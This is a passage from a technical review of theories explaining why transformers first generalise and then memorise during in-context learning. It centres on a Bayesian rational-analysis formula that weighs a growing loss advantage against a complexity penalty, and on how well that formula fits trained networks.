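Gradient descent can also get stuck in poor solutions. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) presents a Bayesian theory of how a copying head forms, in which the learner can't get stuck this way. The theory agreed with networks trained in the usual way, but the researchers had first discarded the runs that got stuck.

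Carroll and colleagues accept that training isn't Bayesian inference. They suggest that an unknown principle, "dynamic internal model selection", governs training and depends mainly on loss and λ. They point out that in many physical and biological systems, the shape of the landscape around low points influences how the system moves. If the same holds for training, λ could affect the path of gradient descent even though gradient descent never computes a posterior.

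They also cite *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), which studied a network small enough for researchers to calculate the loss and λ of individual solutions. One solution has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7, and another has a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. Both Bayesian learning and gradient descent moved abruptly between solutions in this network. This is good evidence that the two kinds of learning can behave alike, but the network was far simpler than a transformer.

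Lau and colleagues provide less direct evidence from an image classifier, in which higher learning rates and smaller batches led to solutions with a lower λ and better accuracy on new images. Gradient descent can therefore favour simple solutions, but how strongly depends on settings that the free-energy formula leaves out.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) supplies part of the missing mathematics. It analyses how gradient descent with added random noise moves among solutions with equally low loss. The noise pulls the weights towards regions where they can vary more freely, and the pull becomes extremely strong near those regions. This supports a preference for simplicity when losses are equal. However, a switch from G to M lowers the loss and makes the network more complex, so the result doesn't cover it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the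 Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the link between the Bayesian theory and stages in ordinary training as conjectural.

A direct test would estimate the loss and λ gaps at several values of D and use some of those values to fix a conversion from training steps to n. The formula should then predict the crossover time at the remaining values. Researchers could also sample from the same transformer's posterior at increasing n and check whether the posterior passes through G and then switches to M, as ordinary training does.

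Even a close match could arise because complex solutions also take longer to learn. To separate the effect of complexity from that of learning speed, an experiment would have to change one solution's λ while keeping the losses and learning speeds fixed, then check whether the crossover moves as predicted. Hoogland and colleagues leave this causal test to future work. *Patterning* (2026), which treats λ as a target for intervention, suggests one way to begin.

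## A Bayesian theory that does not use the weights

Wurgaft and colleagues also treat transience as a trade-off between fit and complexity, but they turn it into a formula that predicts a network's outputs at each training time and task diversity. They use only the training tasks, the two ideal predictors M and G, and three numbers fitted to the networks' outputs, without looking at weights or circuits.

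### Rational analysis

The method comes from cognitive science, where John Anderson introduced it as rational analysis. The researcher specifies a learner's goal, its environment and the limits on what it can compute. They then work out the best behaviour under those conditions and compare it with what the learner does. A psychologist might predict how quickly people forget names from how soon old names stop being useful, without knowing how the brain stores them.

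For a transformer, the goal is a low training loss and the environment is the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues assume two limits: a network learns less from each training sequence than an ideal learner would, and it is biased towards simple solutions. They cite earlier research on neural networks for both. The limits need this independent support because almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of limits.

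### A weighted average of M and G

The theory uses Bayesian inference at two levels. M and G each average over tasks, with the context as evidence. The theory then averages over M and G, with the training data as evidence:

prediction = w × M + (1 − w) × G.

The weight w is the posterior probability of M after training, and is the theory's counterpart of relative distance. In the earlier example with two training urns, one 80% red and one 30% red, M gave red a probability of 0.72 after three red balls and one blue, and G gave 0.67. A network with w = 0.2 should give 0.68.

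In this theory w stays fixed once training stops, whereas a fully Bayesian learner would keep adjusting it to fit the context. Suppose w is 0.993 and a new urn yields 50 red balls in 100. M gives red a probability of 0.30 and G gives it 0.50, so the theory predicts 0.30. But that sequence is about 1,500 times more probable under G than under M, so a fully Bayesian learner would cut M's weight to about 9% and predict 0.48. The difference matters less on the training tasks, where the context seldom contradicts M so strongly. Wurgaft and colleagues apply the theory only to those tasks and leave new ones to future work.

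### How evidence for M builds up

Bayes' rule gives the odds of M against G after training:

P(M | data) / P(G | data) = [P(data | M) / P(data | G)] × [P(M) / P(G)].

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log-odds η. The weight on M is then

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)),

so w is 50% when η is 0, and it approaches 100% as η grows.

The first ratio measures evidence. Each training sequence multiplies the odds by how much more probable M made it than G did. Since the loss is a negative log probability, each sequence adds the loss gap to η on average:

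ΔL = average loss of G − average loss of M, on the training tasks.

The researchers calculate ΔL from the formulas for M and G, without training a network. If ΔL is 0.05 per sequence, 200 sequences would give an ideal learner 10 units of evidence, enough to multiply the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Real networks learn far more slowly, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace the number of training steps, N, with a smaller effective count. They assume that the loss falls as a power law,

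L(n) = L(∞) + A/n^α,

where L(∞) is the level it approaches, A is a constant and α sets how quickly it falls. Each step then counts in proportion to the loss that remains above this level. With α = 0.5, step 10,000 counts a hundredth as much as the first step. Adding up all N steps gives

effective count = γN^(1−α),

where γ is another constant. With α = 0.5, a network has to train four times as long to double its evidence.

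It's plausible that later steps count for less, because small errors produce small weight changes in gradient descent. But the derivation is loose, because it implies that every step counts equally when α is 0, even though the loss then never falls and the network learns nothing. It is safer to treat N^(1−α) as an assumed shape that may fit the data than as a consequence of the power law.

Wurgaft and colleagues also assume that γ is a constant, but their derivation sets it equal to A divided by the predictor's average loss, and M and G have different losses. If each predictor had its own γ, the evidence term would vanish, because γ times the average loss would equal A for both. The formula therefore works only if both predictors share one γ. M's loss also changes with the number of tasks, so even a shared γ might change with D. In practice, γ is a fitted conversion rate from training steps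 to evidence, and its value also includes the effects of batch size and sequence length.

### The complexity penalty

The second ratio in Bayes' rule compares the prior probabilities of M and G. In principle, P(M) is the total prior probability of all the weight settings that make the network compute M. Nobody can calculate this for a transformer, so the theory assumes that P(M) depends on the complexity of M.

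The theory measures a predictor's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. In algorithmic information theory, a predictor's prior probability is proportional to 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves it. Wurgaft and colleagues change this to 2^(−K^β), where β sets how strongly program length counts, because the length of a predictor's program isn't the same as how hard the predictor is to build in a transformer.

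No algorithm can compute K exactly, so the researchers estimate it by compression. For each predictor, they bundle the Python code with any data it needs, which for M includes the complete list of training tasks. They remove comments and unnecessary spaces, and store the data as differences between successive numbers, which can make patterns easier to compress. They run four standard compression programs and take the smallest compressed size as a rough upper limit on K.

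M grows with every added task, whereas G stays the same size. For example, 256 urns with eight colours require 2,048 probabilities. At 32 bits each, that is 65,536 bits before compression. With β = 1, the prior would make M so improbable that no realistic amount of training could overcome it. With β = 0.3, the penalty for the same table is about 28 bits, because 65,536^0.3 is about 28.

The bundle leaves out PyTorch, the library that both predictors use for basic operations. Leaving it out is fair when comparing programs, but some of these operations may be much easier for a transformer than others. The researchers acknowledge this and had to correct the estimate by hand in a few classification experiments. The advantage of compression is that it gives a value for M's complexity at every D.

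Putting evidence and complexity together gives the full formula:

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK

ΔK = log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

The factor log 2, about 0.69, converts bits to the natural logarithms used for the evidence. The paper writes the penalty as ΔK(D)^β, where the exponent applies to each complexity before the subtraction, not to their difference. If K_M is 10,000, K_G is 2,500 and β is 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 × (100 − 50), or about 35. Raising the difference of 7,500 to the power 0.5 would give 87 instead of 50.

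| Quantity | What it stands for | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| N | Training steps | Chosen by the experimenters |
| ΔL | How much better M fits the training tasks than G | Calculated from M and G |
| K_M, K_G | Size of each predictor's program and data | Estimated by compression |
| α | How quickly further steps lose value as evidence | Fitted |
| β | How strongly size counts against a predictor | Fitted |
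| γ | How much evidence training provides overall | Fitted |

Like the free-energy formula, this one weighs a growing advantage in fit against complexity. But here the complexity penalty stays fixed during training, and the evidence grows more slowly than the amount of data.

### The crossover time

Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, the loss gap is 0.05 and the penalty is 10. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

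| Training steps (N) | Evidence (0.05 × √N) | Log-odds (η) | Weight on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 40,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 15 | 5 | 99.3% |

The network starts out close to G and ends up close to M. The crossover comes when the evidence equals the penalty, so η is 0. Solving for N gives

N* = [ΔK / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

Adding tasks usually shrinks the loss gap and raises the penalty. If the gap halves to 0.025 and the penalty doubles to 20, the crossover occurs at √N = 800, so it moves from 40,000 steps to 640,000. The ratio of penalty to gap grows fourfold, but the crossover comes sixteen times later because evidence grows only with the square root of N. If evidence grew in proportion to N, as it does for an ideal learner, the crossover would come four times later.

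The formula fails at the start of training. In the example, it puts more than 99.99% of the weight on G at N = 0, although an untrained network can't generalise. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply the theory only once some mixture of M and G describes the network's outputs reasonably well. They find the best mixture at each point in training and measure the network's distance from it. They start using the theory when this distance is within 10% of its range from the minimum for regression, or 20% for urns and classification. These cut-offs are rules of thumb, and the theory doesn't explain how the network first comes to resemble G.

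### What the theory explains about G

The first of the three questions in the opening section was why a network learns G at all when M has a lower training loss. In the theory, the penalty on M applies from the beginning, but the evidence for M takes time to build up. At 10,000 steps in the example, the evidence favours M by 5 units, too few to outweigh the penalty of 10. With few tasks, the penalty is small and the evidence builds up quickly, so any generalising phase is short.

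This answer depends on the assumed bias towards simplicity, which the theory doesn't derive from gradient descent. As with the free energy explanation, a difference in learning speed could produce the same outputs.

The theory answers the third question, why the network later loses G, more directly. Evidence keeps growing while the penalty stays fixed, so M eventually overtakes G at any finite number of tasks, as in the free-energy account. But with very many tasks, M and G make nearly the same predictions and ΔL approaches zero, so the crossover time can exceed any practical training run. The formula also has no term for limited storage, so if a network can't hold all the tasks, as Gibson and colleagues suspect happens with about 7,000 Markov chains, the predicted crossover might never happen.

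The theory is weakest on the second question, why the network learns G rather than some other imperfect solution, because M and G are its only candidates. Wurgaft and colleagues justify this choice by noting that M and G are the best predictors for the two task distributions in the experiment. They also observed that alternatives, such as always predicting the average in regression, soon describe the network's outputs much worse. This is a good reason to leave the alternatives out of the formula, but it doesn't explain why the network stops using them.

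G depends on the training tasks and isn't simply a default built into transformers. Raventós and colleagues also drew regression tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the usual Gaussian. With enough tasks, the networks matched the best predictor for that distribution, which isn't ridge regression. They evidently learned something about the shape of the wide distribution from a finite sample of tasks, and a complete theory would have to explain how.

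Adding more candidates to the formula would cause new problems. One candidate could be a predictor that stores half of 256 training tasks and handles the rest as G would. If β is 0.5, the penalty for storing half the tasks is about 71% of the full penalty. At the crossover in the example, this predictor would have about 5 units of evidence and a penalty of 7.1, which makes it an eighth as probable as either M or G. But there are more than 10⁷⁵ such predictors, one for each way to choose half the tasks, so together they would have nearly all the probability.

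The original prior, 2^(−K), prevents this because it shrinks fast enough to offset the growing number of possible programs. The modified prior shrinks too slowly when β is below 1, but it works here because the theory has only two candidates.

### Whether in-context learning is Bayesian

Every Bayesian prediction depends on a prior, and much of the disagreement over whether in-context learning is Bayesian comes from researchers using different priors. Xie and colleagues described in-context learning as inference over the concepts behind the training data. Raventós and colleagues applied the same standard in their regression experiments, using a prior that covers only the D training tasks. They called the behaviour of networks trained on many tasks "non-Bayesian" because it departed from M.

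Raventós and colleagues suspected that training has a regularising effect that isn't part of the loss. Their hint was that an explicit penalty on large weights lowered the diversity threshold, although it also made the predictions worse. Wurgaft and colleagues' simplicity bias is a more specific version of the same idea.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, found both close agreement with Bayesian predictions and departures from them. In one regression experiment, each task had ten coefficients. The first was 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the others were random. The transformer's implied coefficients almost exactly matched the Bayesian average over the two groups of tasks, those with 3 and those with −3, however many examples the context contained.

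They also tested whether transformers prefer simple functions in context. They trained networks on sums of waves and checked which frequencies appeared in the predictions after only a few examples. When all frequencies were equally common in training, the networks showed no preference. When either low or high frequencies were more common, the predictions favoured the more common ones. The preference therefore came from the training data. The simplicity bias in Wurgaft and colleagues' theory is different, because it affects which predictor the network learns during training.

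Panwar and colleagues reported an apparent deviation from Bayesian inference when they tested networks on new kinds of functions. They built each function from 10 of 55 possible terms, each a square or a product of inputs, and trained networks on a limited number of these combinations. Networks trained on few combinations failed on new ones. Networks trained on many did equally well on new and familiar combinations, but did worse on the familiar ones than networks trained on few. The researchers saw this as a deviation because the best predictor for the training data wouldn't generalise to new combinations in this way.

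They also saw transience in the regression setting of Raventós and colleagues, with between 128 and 2,048 tasks. At its lowest, the network's error on new tasks matched that of ridge regression. By the end of training, the network's behaviour was between ridge regression and dMMSE.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. G is Bayesian too, with the wide distribution as its prior. If a learner is biased towards simple predictors and gathers evidence slowly, it can be right to give most of the weight to G even though M has a lower training loss. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian under these constraints. They also report an exception, which is that networks trained with a constant learning rate often stop partway between G and M when the theory predicts that they should continue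 to M.

So the two sides mostly agree about which predictor the networks resemble, but disagree about which prior to use as the standard. Under the broader definition, a very wide range of behaviour counts as Bayesian if there is enough freedom to choose the prior. Wurgaft and colleagues limit this freedom by taking the priors inside M and G from the experiment and fitting only three numbers. How useful it is to call the networks Bayesian therefore depends on whether the formula predicts behaviour it wasn't fitted to.

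*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that before people can fully use in-context learning as a Bayesian method, they need a way to adjust how much the prior counts relative to the examples. A Bayesian learner normally has a prior and a separate rule for how each hypothesis generates data. In-context learning produces only the final prediction, so a user can't adjust that balance.

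### A test on language models

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models, again as inference over hidden concepts. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had reported evidence against such an account in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Their test doesn't require a particular prior and applies to exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as balls drawn from an urn.

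The test relies on the martingale property. If a model generates extra data and then predicts the next item, its average prediction should be the same as before, because its own guesses contain no new information. G passes this test. After three red balls and one blue, it gives red a probability of 2/3. If it then generates a red ball, its next prediction for red is 5/7, and if it generates a blue one, 4/7. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, which is again 2/3. M passes for the same reason.

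Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several versions of GPT, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on simulated data. After 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when they generated 100 more. Most models also failed with random numbers from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with short texts about patients' symptoms. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with extra data than Bayesian inference requires. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

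The failures over long continuations are the least convincing part of the evidence, because small mistakes accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course with each item, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 items. Falck and colleagues recognise this problem, so they use short continuations in most of their tests and look for large deviations. They also suggest that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the coin flips.

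A model could also violate the martingale property because it treats the order of the data as meaningful. Order matters in ordinary text, and a Bayesian learner whose prior allows for trends wouldn't have to satisfy the property. The experiments therefore show that these models don't behave like Bayesian learners whose prior makes order irrelevant, but they don't rule out Bayesian inference with a broader prior.

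Wurgaft and colleagues cite this work but don't run the test on their networks. Their formula fails it slightly near the crossover, because the weight on M doesn't change with the context. With the two urns and w = 0.5, the formula gives red a probability of 0.6944 after three red balls and one blue, but the average prediction after one generated ball is 0.6941.

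## How well the Bayesian theory predicts transformers

Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula on their 72 maps of relative distance. Each map covers eleven networks, which makes 792 training runs in total. The networks are small, with 64 numbers per position and one attention head per layer, and the urn networks have only one layer. Within a map, each set of training tasks contains all the smaller sets, so raising D adds tasks without replacing any.

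For each map, they fitted α, β and γ once for all eleven networks together. An optimiser adjusted the three numbers to bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the networks' outputs on 80% of the combinations of N and D. They kept the other 20% to check the result.

The held-out combinations come from the same eleven networks as the fitted ones, so this check mostly tests whether the formula can interpolate between the fitted combinations. Predicting what happens in a much longer run is harder, and only the experiment on crossover times comes close to testing that.

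### What the scores measure

| Setting | Match with the networks' outputs | Correlation between the weight on M and relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The scores for the match with outputs are averages over the maps in each setting.

R² is the share of the variation in the networks' predictions that the formula reproduces, so 0.97 leaves 3% unexplained. That is a very good score, but a bad formula could also score quite well here. With 8 coefficients and 32 examples, ridge regression (G) can estimate the coefficients well after roughly eight examples, and it nearly agrees with dMMSE (M) from then on. By a rough calculation, a formula that predicted pure G for a network that had fully switched to M would still have an R² close to 0.9, so only a narrow range of high scores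 separates good formulas from bad ones.

Agreement is presumably the share of final items for which the formula and the network assign higher probability to the same label. Guessing would give 0.5, but M and G give the same label to many familiar items, so the formula would often match the network even with a wrong weight.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the predictions. If a network gives three colours probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the formula gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the correlation is a perfect 1.

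The correlations with relative distance are more informative, because relative distance removes what M and G have in common. The researchers didn't fit the formula to the relative distances directly, but a network whose outputs match a mixture with weight w must have a relative distance close to w. The result is impressive mainly because the formula had to predict the right weight at hundreds of combinations of N and D using only three fitted numbers.

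A correlation also ignores differences in scale. If the formula predicts weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the measured relative distances are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, the correlation is 1 even though the network never finishes memorising. Some of the networks do stop before they have fully memorised.

### Three numbers for a whole map

Park and colleagues fitted mixtures of four behaviours on Markov chains, and these also match the networks almost perfectly. But their method searches for new mixture weights for every combination of checkpoint and D, so each fit applies only to one combination.

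With two predictors instead of four, this method needs one number for each combination of N and D. Wurgaft and colleagues count over 900 such numbers for many of their maps, while their formula uses three. Because the formula specifies how the weight depends on N and D, it can also predict results for conditions nobody has fitted, and it offers a reason for the change in weight.

The separately fitted weights also have advantages. They can follow any path, including one where a network memorises, generalises and then memorises again. The formula can't describe that path, because its weight on M keeps rising as long as M fits the training tasks better than G. The fitted weights also predicted the rise in error on new chains, whereas the formula was tested only on sequences from training tasks.

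The two methods are useful together because separately fitted weights show the best that any mixture of M and G can do. If the formula does worse than this, its weights are wrong. If even the best mixture does badly, the network is doing something other than M or G.

Wurgaft and colleagues expect that their formula could easily be extended to the four behaviours on Markov chains. The extended formula would have to model the choice between single-state and pair statistics as well as the choice between memorising and generalising.

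### Removing each fitted number

The researchers also checked whether the formula needs all three numbers. When they removed any one of them, it matched the networks worse.

Without β, the formula counts the full compressed size of M against it, a far larger penalty than the networks apply. If α is removed instead, every training step counts equally as evidence, and the formula predicts that memorising proceeds much too fast. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 10 and α at 0.5, the weight on M rose from 0.7% to 99.3% between 10,000 and 90,000 steps. If α is 0 and the crossover stays at 40,000 steps, the same rise happens between 20,000 and 60,000.

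These results show that every part of the formula is needed, but the comparisons are only with simpler versions of it. A purely descriptive curve, whose midpoint grows as some power of D, would also need about three numbers and wouldn't use loss or complexity. Comparing the formula with such a curve would show how much the calculated loss gaps and compressed code sizes contribute.

### The shape of the transition

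The formula makes some predictions that the researchers could check separately, mostly on the urn networks. First, relative distance should follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, when plotted against N^(1−α). When plotted against N, the curve should have a long tail, because later steps add less evidence.

To test this, they fitted a separate curve to each network:

relative distance = a / (1 + exp(−b(N^(1−α) − N₀))).

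Here a is the level at which the curve flattens, b is its steepness, and N₀ is its midpoint. The value of α comes from the earlier fit, and a, b and N₀ are free parameters. The curves fit very closely, even at high D, where relative distance rises only slowly.

This supports the predicted shape. The full formula also requires a to be 1, because the network should eventually match M, but the fitted values often differ from 1. It also implies that b equals γΔL, so the steepness should shrink in proportion to the loss gap as the number of tasks grows. Comparing b with the calculated gaps would be a stricter test than fitting each network freely.

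Second, the theory predicts that behaviour will change fastest near the crossover, so at intermediate D a small change in training time or in the number of tasks should have a large effect. The relative distance maps show this as a fairly narrow boundary between the two regions.

The additional evidence for this prediction of a sharp boundary is weaker than the maps themselves. Wurgaft and colleagues report that the second derivative of relative distance, which measures how quickly the slope changes, is largest at the boundary. But they calculated it from the fitted sigmoids, which are steep near their midpoints by construction. The second derivative is also an odd choice, because on a sigmoid plotted against N^(1−α) it is zero at the midpoint, where the slope peaks. Its magnitude peaks on either side, where the curve has reached about 21% and 79% of its final height.

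### How crossover time grows with task diversity

The third prediction is that doubling the number of tasks, D, more than doubles the crossover time, N*. This depends on the fitted numbers and the calculated loss gap as well as the form of the equation, so it tests the theory better than the general shape of the curve does. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, and M's compressed size doubles with D. The penalty then grows by about 23% with each doubling. Since N* depends on the square of the ratio of the penalty to the loss gap, it would rise by only about 52% if the gap stayed constant. For N* to double, the gap must also shrink by about 13%.

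Training for 100,000 steps was enough to test the theory with up to 128 urns. The tests with more urns use the extended runs, which lasted 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million steps (640 million sequences) for 512. In all these runs, the researchers lowered the learning rate in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps.

The observed crossover time did grow faster than in proportion to D, and the formula predicted it well at most values. The two crossovers at the highest diversities came later than predicted because the networks moved towards M more slowly than expected. This supports the claim of faster-than-proportional growth, since the delays make the growth even steeper. But it also means the formula was inaccurate in the runs that come closest to a real forecast.

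The step at which the regression networks of Raventós and colleagues came closest to G grew much more slowly, roughly as D to the power 0.47. But the closest approach is when a network starts to move away from G, while the crossover is when it is halfway to M. Adding tasks could delay the halfway point much more than the start. The settings also differ, so the two exponents don't contradict each other.

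On Markov chains, the delay that Gibson and colleagues measured before memorising begins also grows steeply with D, although they didn't fit the Bayesian formula to it.

### Wider networks memorise more

Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the feed-forward block, for example from 32 to 512 units. Wider networks stayed close to M up to a higher number of tasks, so the boundary between the two regions moved upwards. When they fitted the formula separately at each width, β fell exponentially with width. They suggest that larger models penalise complexity less.

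A small change in β greatly changes when the crossover comes. In the earlier example with 256 urns, lowering β from 0.30 to 0.25 cuts the penalty from about 28 bits to 16. If α is 0.5 and G's own complexity is negligible, the crossover then comes after about a third as many steps.

The formula has no term for width, so it didn't predict this effect. The researchers observed the effect and found that they could account for it by adjusting β, one of the fitted numbers. The regular decline in β with width suggests a new test. They could fit β at a few widths, extend the trend to a new width and predict the whole map before training any networks at that width.

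The effect had the same direction in other experiments. Park and colleagues' wider network also needed many more Markov chains before it generalised from pairs. They saw no reason why a wider network would be worse at generalising, so they concluded that memorising develops relatively faster in a bigger network. The same outputs could therefore result from a lower penalty on complexity or from faster memorising. The fit doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because β measures how strongly additional tasks delay the crossover, whatever causes the delay.

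Raventós and colleagues found that adding width or layers to their small 4-layer network raised its diversity threshold, but widening their 8-layer network made no difference. They suspect that capacity stops mattering once a network is large enough. Park and colleagues note that Kirsch and colleagues found the opposite effect in image classification, where wider networks learned to generalise sooner.

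### What the tests leave out

The high scores don't cover the start of training, so they are evidence about how networks move between M and G, not about how they first reach G. The researchers also look at the trained networks to decide where the formula starts to apply, so the formula alone can't predict that point.

All the fits also use sequences from the training tasks, where an error in the formula's weight has little effect on its prediction. In the earlier example with two training urns, M gave red a probability of 0.72 after four balls and G gave 0.67, so an error of 0.1 in the weight changes the prediction by only about 0.005. For a new urn that yields 50 red balls in 100, M gives 0.30 and G gives 0.50, so the same error changes the prediction by 0.02.

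New tasks would therefore be a more demanding test. They would also be more interesting, because the puzzle is why the network succeeds on tasks it hasn't seen.

Classification provides less evidence about transience than the other two settings, because often only one or two values of D in a classification map show a clear rise and fall in generalisation. Most of the classification networks therefore test whether the formula can distinguish memorising from generalising, but provide little evidence about when one replaces the other.

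### When compressed code size is the wrong measure

In the three classification conditions where each item consists of 16 numbers instead of 8, the formula didn't work without a manual correction. With few item-label pairs, M and G performed almost equally well on the training data and had compressed code of about the same size, so neither the loss gap nor the complexity term strongly favoured either one. Yet the trained networks were very close to M.

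Within the theory, this can only mean that storing a few items is much simpler for a transformer than copying a label from the context. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore multiplied the compressed size of G by five in these conditions. The formula then fit well, although it still gave M too little weight at some low values of D.

The correction is effectively a fourth fitted number, chosen after the researchers had seen the results. It affects only 3 of the 72 maps, but they include every classification map with 16-number items. The need for it also reveals a general problem with using compressed code size as the measure. Copying a label from a matching item takes a few lines of Python, but a transformer has to learn which items to compare and how sharply to focus on the best match. Code size doesn't reflect that difficulty, and β can't correct for it because β has the same effect on any two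 programs of the same size.

The speed of learning could instead explain how these networks behave. A network can store a handful of labels quickly, so it might memorise them before it learns to copy. Once it has memorised them, little error remains to drive further learning. This would produce the same behaviour even if G were no more complex than it looks.

### Networks that stop partway

According to the formula, the weight on M should approach 100% with enough training, but many of the networks levelled off partway between G and M when trained with a constant learning rate. This is especially clear in a network trained on 256 urns.

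Wurgaft and colleagues looked for a remedy in older work by Geman and Geman on random search. A search is more likely to reach the best solution if it starts with large random moves and slowly reduces them. The counterpart in training is annealing, or lowering the learning rate over time. When the researchers did this, some urn and regression networks continued moving much closer to M.

Annealing doesn't reliably remove the plateau. Training for longer could bring it back, even in a setup where annealing had worked over fewer steps. In regression, the result also depended on the length of the warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises. Annealing worked with a warm-up of 500 steps, but most of the benefit disappeared with 5,000. The formula has no term for the learning rate, so it can't explain either effect.

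One plausible reason for the plateau is that a high learning rate keeps disturbing the weights, so they can't settle into the precise values that M requires. This would fit with what Lau and colleagues observed in an image classifier, where higher learning rates led to solutions that need less precise weights. Annealing helped some networks without changing their size, so lack of storage can't be the main cause in those networks.

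A plateau could also mean that a network has memorised some tasks and not others. If it had memorised half of the urns and generalised on the rest, its average relative distance would be about 0.5, the same as for a network that mixes M and G equally on every urn. Measuring relative distance separately for each task would distinguish the two cases. Gibson and colleagues made a similar measurement on Markov chains and found that networks trained on many chains memorised only some of them.

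Annealing hurts generalisation in these experiments because it helps the network move away from G. The researchers note that the opposite may hold in more realistic training, where the useful solution is often complex.

### What "without the weights" means

Wurgaft and colleagues' theory predicts a transformer's outputs without access to its weights. This is an achievement, because a theory based on circuits would need a different analysis for each setting. But their theory needs a lot of other information.

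Calculating M requires the complete list of training tasks, and calculating G requires the distribution that produced them. The researchers also need trained networks, because they fit α, β and γ to the networks' outputs, and the values differ between settings. The 72 maps needed 216 fitted numbers, three for each. Until someone can predict these numbers in advance, a researcher with a new task or architecture has to train some networks before using the formula to predict how the rest will behave.

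For language models, the main obstacle is that researchers know neither the training tasks nor the distribution behind them.

### Whether generalisation can last for ever

Raventós and colleagues concluded that above a certain number of regression tasks, further training only brings a network closer to G. Wurgaft and colleagues say one of their results refutes this. Their networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks still generalised after 100,000 steps, but were moving closer to both G and M, and faster towards M.

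Suppose G and M are 1 unit apart. Early in training, the network is 0.32 from G and 1.00 from M, and later it is 0.25 from G and 0.87 from M. It has moved closer to both, yet its relative distance has risen from 0.16 to 0.19. A pure mixture of M and G couldn't do this, because moving towards one would take it further from the other. The outputs must also contain errors that neither predictor makes, and these errors shrink as training continues. Anyone who looks only at the distance from G, as Raventós and colleagues did in making their claim, could therefore miss a slow drift towards M.

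The rising relative distance shows that a network can approach G and still be drifting towards M, but it doesn't show that the network will ever reach M. Given the trend, Wurgaft and colleagues think all their networks would probably start to move away from G eventually, but they acknowledge that this could take a very long time.

Their evidence also doesn't quite cover the networks in dispute. In the smaller network of Raventós and colleagues, 512 tasks were well below the threshold, where a later move to M is no surprise. Since thresholds vary between networks, 512 tasks might be above the threshold in one experiment and below it in another. But the length of training also differs greatly. Wurgaft and colleagues trained their regression networks on 12.8 million sequences, while the longest runs of Raventós and colleagues used about a billion, 80 times as many. Above the threshold, the networks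 in those runs learned much like one given a new task in every sequence, and reached similar accuracy.

In the annealing experiments, a falling learning rate sometimes helped networks reach M, which makes it harder to tell whether the falling learning rate in those long runs hid a late move to M.

Wurgaft and colleagues accept that if the loss gap were close enough to zero, generalisation could persist however long training lasted. But M and G would then make nearly the same predictions, so switching to M would hardly change the network's behaviour.

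Gibson and colleagues infer that the network can store at most about 7,000 Markov chains. Beyond that limit, generalisation would be permanent for a different reason, because M would still have a lower loss in principle but the network couldn't implement it. They compare this with recent work on diffusion models, which also points to a model-dependent threshold beyond which long training no longer leads to overfitting.

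The Bayesian theory could include a storage limit by giving M a prior probability of zero, and therefore an infinite penalty, when a network can't implement it. But compressed code size can't reveal such a limit, because it depends only on the predictor, not the network. β does vary with the network, but no value of β makes the penalty finite at 5,000 tasks and infinite at 8,000.

The existing measurements can't distinguish a delay that becomes infinite at some D from one that only grows very fast. On the curve that Gibson and colleagues fitted, the delay at 6,500 chains is 144 times as long as at 1,000. A delay proportional to D to the power 2.7 would increase by about the same factor and remain finite at every D. At 4,000 chains, however, the fitted curve gives a delay 4 times as long as at 1,000, while the power law gives one about 42 times as long. A single power of D therefore can't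 match the fitted curve over the whole range, but a more flexible curve that stays finite might. To settle the question, researchers would need long training runs close to the D at which the delay supposedly becomes infinite, in networks of different sizes. If storage is the cause, a larger network should memorise at values of D where a smaller one never does.

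## Generalisation as an early stage of memorisation

The explanations based on learning speed, complexity and Bayesian inference treat G and M as rivals. Turnbull and Simon argue that in linear regression the model only ever learns M. It learns the simplest parts of M first, and those parts alone make nearly the same predictions as G. On this view, generalisation is a stage on the way to memorising, and it disappears if training continues long enough.

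### A learner with fixed features

To work this out mathematically, Turnbull and Simon studied kernel regression instead of a transformer. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs:

prediction(z) = Σⱼ aⱼ K(z, zⱼ).

Here K is the kernel, a fixed formula for similarity, and training only sets the weights aⱼ. Each z is a whole sequence of L examples followed by a final x whose y is missing. A transformer can develop new internal features during training, such as an attention head that attends to matching items. Because kernel regression can't do this, it is less capable but much easier to analyse.

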